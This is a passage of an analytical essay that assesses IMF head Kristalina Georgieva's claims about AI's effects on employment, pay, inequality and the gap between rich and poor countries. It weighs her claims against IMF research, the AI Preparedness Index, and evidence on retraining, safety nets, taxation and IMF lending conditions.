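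Education better predicts who will gain. In the six countries the staff note examines in detail, graduates are more exposed to AI than other workers, but much of their extra exposure is in jobs that AI may complement. They also seem better placed to move into such jobs. In Britain and Brazil, more than a third of graduates who left occupations with high exposure and low complementarity moved to ones with high complementarity, usually for higher pay. Workers without degrees made this move less often.

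Cazzaniga and colleagues offer some evidence for Georgieva's view that older workers could struggle to adapt. British and Brazilian workers aged 55 and over who lost their jobs were less likely than younger ones to be working a year later. Cazzaniga and colleagues also cite Braxton and Taska, who attribute 45 percent of the earnings people lose after unemployment to technological change, mainly because workers without new skills end up in lower-paid jobs that use their old ones.

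Later evidence has not supported her more hopeful view of younger workers, at least for people looking for their first jobs. By January 2026 Georgieva was saying that AI eliminated the tasks "entry-level jobs present", according to Fortune, and the American research on workers aged 22 to 25 supports that claim. The staff note had anticipated the problem, pointing out that many graduates start in jobs such as clerical work and move to better ones in their twenties and thirties. If AI removes the starting jobs, these graduates may never reach the jobs that AI would have improved. Georgieva did not mention this risk in 2024.

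### What Georgieva said about pay in 2026

In Davos on 23 January 2026, Georgieva said that AI had already enhanced one in ten jobs in advanced economies and that the workers in those jobs earned more. She said they spent some of the extra money at local restaurants and other businesses, which raised demand for low-skilled workers. She added that total employment even seemed to increase slightly (quoted in Bove, 2026, *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer*).

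Georgieva was less hopeful about people in the middle. She said that workers whose jobs AI did not change might see their pay stagnate or fall, and that the middle class would "inevitably" feel the effects, according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026). In the staff note's high-complementarity scenario, by contrast, the losses fall on low earners. If the middle loses ground while both ends gain, the effect on overall inequality depends on how much each group gains or loses.

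Other evidence on pay points in the same direction but is hard to interpret. Bove cites a PwC analysis of nearly a billion job advertisements, which found that workers with AI skills earned 56 percent more than people in similar jobs that did not require them. This does not show that AI raised anyone's wages by 56 percent, because employers who want AI skills may also want other abilities that command higher pay. The premium could also shrink as more people learn to use AI.

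To show the effect on local businesses, Bove cites studies in San Francisco that found each new local technology job created 4.4 other jobs, for people such as cooks, shop assistants and dentists. But a new job brings a whole salary into the local economy, while AI may add only a small amount to an existing salary, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when AI improves existing jobs.

In October 2026 Georgieva emphasized capital more. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reports her warning in Bangkok that AI risked tilting the economy towards capital and away from labour. In her blog post three days later, she wrote that AI might raise growth but "could also reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". The word "could" makes this a weaker claim about inequality than the one she made in 2024.

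Georgieva may have overstated the danger to labour income, as opposed to labour's share of total income. In simulations by Rockall and colleagues, the labour share falls by between 5.5 and 10.2 percentage points, but average wages stay almost the same because the economy grows. Some workers earn less, but a falling labour share does not by itself mean that workers as a whole do.

In the same post, Georgieva warned that disappointing revenue or earnings at AI companies could lower share prices, and that in a severe case losses could spread around the world. Owners of capital may therefore not keep gaining. A crash might reduce wealth inequality by making the rich poorer, but people could also lose their jobs.

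On 16 October Georgieva again discussed the service jobs she had welcomed in January. She still thought AI's net effect on jobs was positive, but added that "services don't pay a lot". *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes her as saying that young people who would once have had routine professional jobs were "now serving coffee in Starbucks". Earlier that week, Fore had reported that Georgieva doubted any young person wanted to be a barista "as their professional future".

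The two accounts are compatible, because the same café job can be a step up for someone with few qualifications and a step down for a graduate. But they imply opposite effects on pay. More spending by well-paid professionals should raise wages in cafés and restaurants, while competition from graduates should hold them down. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figures for recent American graduates suggest that the shift she described had been small so far.

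### From inequality to social tensions

The staff note offers little support for Georgieva's further claim that inequality leads to social tensions. Cazzaniga and colleagues write that history shows "economic pressures can lead to social unrest and demands for political change". They give no example and do not estimate how much unrest a given rise in inequality would cause. Their concern also differs slightly from hers, since they refer to job losses as well as changes in income distribution.

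The high-productivity scenario is the more dangerous one if people resent a widening gap, because it makes the gap widest. The scenario in which low earners lose 2 percent is worse if people resent becoming poorer, even though the gap is smaller. The model does not include politics, so it cannot show which reaction is more likely.

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, gave a more specific reason for concern when he spoke beside Georgieva in Bangkok. He compared AI to freer trade, which created great wealth overall, though many millions of people lost their livelihoods. Without a system to help the losers cope, he said, "you get a backlash", according to Kurtenbach. On this view, people protest because nobody compensates them for their losses, and the size of the gap matters less. This reasoning fits Georgieva's call for safety nets better than her own wording did, though it rests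 on an analogy rather than a measurement.

Satya Nadella raised a related worry in January, that AI could lose its "social permission" if a handful of powerful firms kept the benefits, according to Business Today. Rockall and colleagues add that job disruption and growing wealth inequality might lead to political resistance and regulation that slow AI adoption. Slower adoption would limit the inequality but also reduce the gains in output.

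Dozens of people marched peacefully in Bangkok during the October meetings to draw attention to growing inequality and other frustrations. Kurtenbach does not link the protests to AI.

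## The gap between rich and poor countries, and the policies she proposed

Georgieva feared that low-income countries would fall further behind because they have so few jobs that AI could make more productive. She had described this in Davos as "opportunity lost."

She may fear that poor countries will gain less from AI than rich ones, or that AI will make them poorer than they would have been without it. Her remarks mostly support the first reading, but the staff note gives reasons to take the second seriously.

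AI had not caused the divergence that, in her words, "undermines global security", and she offered no evidence for the link to security.

### How AI could widen the gap

Cazzaniga and colleagues write that AI could draw work and investment away from poorer countries. Companies in rich countries have moved work such as call centres to emerging markets because wages are lower there. If AI can answer the calls, that advantage disappears and the work may return. Investors may also move money out of poorer countries and into the firms that profit most from AI, which are mainly in rich countries. The economists did not model either effect and call both highly uncertain.

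*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by IMF economists (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), extends the argument to factories. Many countries have grown richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and robots could make it worthwhile to produce those goods in rich countries again. Migration might also help less, because rich countries would need fewer foreign workers. These ideas come from a December 2025 workshop where IMF staff and outside experts discussed what might happen if AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. They are informed opinions about an assumed future, so they are weaker evidence than measured effects.

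Poor countries could also gain a great deal. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that AI could help diagnose patients where there are few doctors, adapt lessons to pupils where there are few qualified teachers, and warn farmers about pests. Lenders could use unconventional data to judge borrowers without a credit history, although such systems may be biased. With enough investment, some countries might skip a stage of development that richer countries went through. They might then attract more work from abroad instead of losing it.

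The usual example of leapfrogging is M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for sending and saving money by mobile phone. It spread quickly because many Kenyans had no bank branch nearby. AI medical advice could spread for a similar reason, but M-Pesa needed little more than a basic phone and a mobile network.

Georgieva discussed the gap between rich and poor countries in January 2025, on a Davos panel called "AI: Lifting All Boats". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, she agreed that anyone with a phone could use AI for a diagnosis or a lesson. She said it was harder to make AI part of a country's economic growth, because producing data and running the systems takes far more energy and equipment. She worried that for many people in developing countries the panel's theme was "a bit theoretical", since a rising tide does not help "if you don't have a boat".

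Paula Ingabire, the Rwandan minister, was again more hopeful. She said a study had found that even basic uses of AI could add at least 6 percent to Rwanda's GDP. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said there was no shortage of capital for AI infrastructure and that his company would "go where there is demand". He meant this as encouragement, but investment that follows demand may bypass poor countries. Smith said a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, a country of about 50 million people, would be hard to justify unless neighbouring countries agreed to use it too. Georgieva also favoured regional cooperation, and was considering joint economic assessments for groups of countries, like those the IMF conducts for the eurozone.

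### What the AI Preparedness Index measures

Georgieva advised leaders in 2024 to look at the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on how ready they are to adopt AI. The staff note introduced it with scores for 125 countries, and the IMF later extended it to 174. It has four components:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labour market policies, including social protection
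- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

Each component combines several indicators from official statistics and opinion surveys. The economists rescale every indicator so that the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1, average the indicators within each component, and then average the four components.

Georgieva said that Singapore came top, followed by the United States, Denmark and Germany. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) gives Singapore a score of 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77 and Germany 0.75, which puts Germany behind several smaller European countries. Differences this small mean little, and the gap between these countries and Bangladesh (0.38) or Nigeria (0.34) matters much more. Georgieva also said that the countries at the bottom were all low-income ones, but the scores of low-income countries and emerging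 markets overlap. Senegal, a low-income country, scores 0.40, slightly above Egypt and Pakistan, which the IMF classes as emerging markets.

The index measures conditions that helped countries adopt earlier technologies, not how much AI they use. Cazzaniga and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs to adopt AI widely. As a check, they show that the index's components tend to be higher in countries where more people work in information and communications. This correlation is reassuring, but it cannot prove that a higher score leads to more use of AI.

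The ranking also relies on a simple average, so a high score for infrastructure can fully make up for a low score for skills, even though the economists argue that good infrastructure is of limited use without skilled workers. They tried a different statistical method of combining the indicators and got almost identical results, so the ranking is fairly robust. But it still cannot show which single weakness may be holding a country back.

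The scores also do not measure absolute quantities, because zero stands for the worst country rather than for having no infrastructure. In October 2026 Georgieva cited the index when she wrote that advanced economies were "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries", but a score three times as high does not mean three times as much equipment. If 20 percent of people were online in the worst country and 100 percent in the best, countries with 44 and 92 percent online would score 0.3 and 0.9. The second score is three times the first, but the share of people online is only about twice as large. The gap she described is real, but the index cannot be used to show that it is threefold.

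### How large the gap might be

Cerutti and colleagues used the index to estimate how AI might affect output in different parts of the world. They started from the productivity gains that earlier IMF studies had projected for Britain and adjusted them for each region:

productivity gain = British gain × (P × E) / (British P × British E) × A

P is preparedness, E is the share of jobs highly exposed to AI, and A is access to chips, data and other technology. The main scenarios set A to 1 everywhere, which assumes that every country can buy what it needs. The economists then put the gains from AI into a model of world trade and investment. The table shows how much higher output is after ten years than it would be without those gains.

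| Region | High productivity growth | Low productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

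Every region gains in the model, which supports the milder version of Georgieva's claim. Low-income countries gain half as much as the United States, which fits the gap of "about 50%" she gave on the panel three months before the paper appeared. She also said there that AI could lift global growth by 0.8 percent, apparently meaning 0.8 percentage points a year. The paper's optimistic scenario implies about half that, since world output rises by nearly 4 percent over a decade. Her October 2026 figure of about half a point a year is much closer.

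The formula largely determines which regions gain most. Other things being equal, a country that scores half as high as another on preparedness gets half the productivity gain. The paper therefore estimates how large the gap would be if preparedness and exposure matter as the formula assumes, but it does not test whether they do.

The measure of exposure probably understates what poor countries could gain from AI, because it counts only jobs that people already do. A village with no doctor has no medical job for AI to improve, so the measure leaves out the benefit of medical advice from AI, even though that advice might be worth more there than in a city with many clinics. On the other hand, the model leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership of firms, so it cannot show call-centre workers losing their jobs or profits from AI going to shareholders abroad.

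Two further scenarios test what policy could change. In one, export restrictions or other obstacles halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China. Their output gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. In the other, poorer countries raise their preparedness to the level of the best in their group. Low-income countries would go from 0.38 to 0.48, about Vietnam's score, which by the formula would raise their productivity gain by roughly a quarter. The gap narrows but remains wide, partly because fewer of their workers would have jobs in which AI is useful.

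### Countries left out of the boom

By 2026 some countries were earning money by supplying equipment for AI. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, reports that Georgieva said in a speech in Singapore on 7 October that the boom was bypassing most countries. Seven of the ten largest traders in AI-related goods were in Asia and the Pacific. She added that AI was increasing demand for energy, which pushed up the prices of fuel, fertiliser and food. Higher prices could harm a poor country that imports these goods, even if nobody there uses AI or loses a job to it.

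The figure in the headline of Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) does not by itself show that poor countries are falling behind, because large economies would account for most of the world's growth even if every country grew at the same rate. Georgieva also named China and India, which have about a third of the world's population, among the countries benefiting. If their incomes rise quickly, inequality among the world's people could fall while the poorest countries drop further behind.

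allAfrica reports that at a panel in Bangkok that month, Georgieva put the exposure of poor countries at 23 percent and said that this low figure reflected slower adoption of AI, not greater protection from it. Her earlier explanation, that fewer people there do mental work, was better, because the IMF's exposure measure does not account for adoption. But she was right that low exposure is no protection, since a country can lose export work or pay more for fuel whatever jobs its own workers do.

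### What she wanted governments to do

Following the staff note, Georgieva advised in 2024 that all countries should provide safety nets and retrain workers whose jobs AI threatens. Advanced economies and the better-prepared emerging markets should also invest in innovation and strengthen regulation, while poorer countries should begin with digital infrastructure and skills. This order makes sense because a sophisticated AI law does little for people without a reliable internet connection. Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that many low-income countries have little money to spend and should choose projects with high returns.

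In October 2026 she wrote that, to pay for this, governments in sub-Saharan Africa would need to improve conditions for business and offer targeted subsidies and guarantees to attract private finance. Such guarantees can bring in investors cheaply, but taxpayers bear the loss if a project fails.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for job seekers. The average effect on employment was close to zero at first but became more positive after two or three years, especially for programmes that taught skills. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied an American scheme that gives retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. He compared similar applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials. Those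 who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

These results suggest that retraining can help but works slowly, so people need an income while they learn. The results may also overstate how much retraining will help workers affected by AI. A factory worker who retrained as a bookkeeper moved into an occupation that trade had not affected, whereas AI may affect the new occupation too. Barhoumi and colleagues report in a footnote that participants in the IMF's workshop raised this concern. When an audience member at the 2025 panel asked who should be most involved in reskilling, Georgieva answered "all of the above", which leaves open who would pay.

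**Safety nets.** In her October 2026 post, Georgieva recommended keeping traditional protections such as unemployment insurance. These suit experienced employees who lose their jobs but do much less for the young people she had described as particularly vulnerable. Unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past work, which a graduate who cannot find a first job doesn't have. It also misses most informal workers in poor countries, who work without a contract or contributions.

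Barhoumi and colleagues go further than she did. They argue that if AI spreads quickly, governments should make support depend less on having had a job. In extreme cases, they expect growing pressure to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They also point out that passing a law is not enough, because people often fail to claim help when the rules are complicated or they feel ashamed.

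Georgieva wanted tax systems that neither favour automation too much nor impede it. Suppose a firm pays a worker $50,000 and owes $10,000 in payroll tax, while software that does the same job costs $55,000. The firm saves $5,000 by replacing the worker, but only because of the tax. A neutral system would remove that incentive. It also would not tax software so heavily that firms avoided it even when it cost less than a worker before tax.

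Neutrality prevents wasteful automation but does not distribute the gains from worthwhile automation. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore propose stronger taxes on individuals' capital income and on unusually high profits, while advising against blunt "robot taxes". These taxes would address the rising returns to capital, which Georgieva's 2024 remedies did not. Countries that buy AI services from abroad will find this approach hard to apply, because their revenue from taxing wages may fall while the profits arise elsewhere.

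### Spending more while cutting budgets

Georgieva asked governments for new spending on safety nets, training and infrastructure while also asking them to tighten their budgets. The World Economic Forum's transcript of her 2024 Davos interview quotes her as saying that fiscal policy must "stop delivering buffers" for future shocks. She almost certainly meant "start", since she then said that governments needed to tighten so that they would have resources later. She acknowledged that tightening would be very difficult in a year when about half the world's population was due to vote. In Singapore in 2026 she again urged countries to rein in public spending while protecting their most vulnerable people.

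The two requests are compatible. A government can cut a fuel subsidy that mostly benefits car owners and spend part of the savings on unemployment benefits. If it borrows less in good years, it can also afford more help when many people lose their jobs. But this works best for countries that have wasteful spending to cut or time to save. Georgieva said that some low-income countries had to choose between public welfare and repaying expensive loans. She wrote in her October post that, with debt already high, "policymakers will need to make hard choices", though AI could also erode the tax revenue they were relying on.

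Critics of the IMF, including Oxfam and Human Rights Watch, doubt that its safeguards are strong enough to protect social spending when governments make those choices. Oxfam (2023), in *IMF Social Spending Floors*, calculated that for every dollar the IMF had encouraged a group of poorer countries to spend on public services, it had told them to cut four dollars elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2023), in *Bandage on a Bullet Wound*, examined loans to 38 countries and found that the great majority came with austerity measures.

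The main safeguard is a social spending floor, a minimum that a borrowing government agrees to spend on areas such as health, education and cash benefits. The IMF tells its critics that these floors protect the poor, and that countries usually come to it already in crisis and would have to cut more without its loans. The second point is serious, because comparing budgets before and after a loan does not show what would have happened without it. But a floor helps only if it is high enough and the IMF enforces it. If prices rise by 10 percent and the floor stays the same, a government can meet it while spending about 9 percent less in real terms. Most floors are also targets that a country can miss without automatically losing its loan.

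This record matters for Georgieva's proposals because the countries least prepared for AI are often those that may need to borrow from the IMF. In her October post, she promised them policy advice, help building expertise and, "when necessary, financial support within our core macroeconomic mandate". That financial support would mostly be loans, which the countries would have to repay even if AI had not made them richer.
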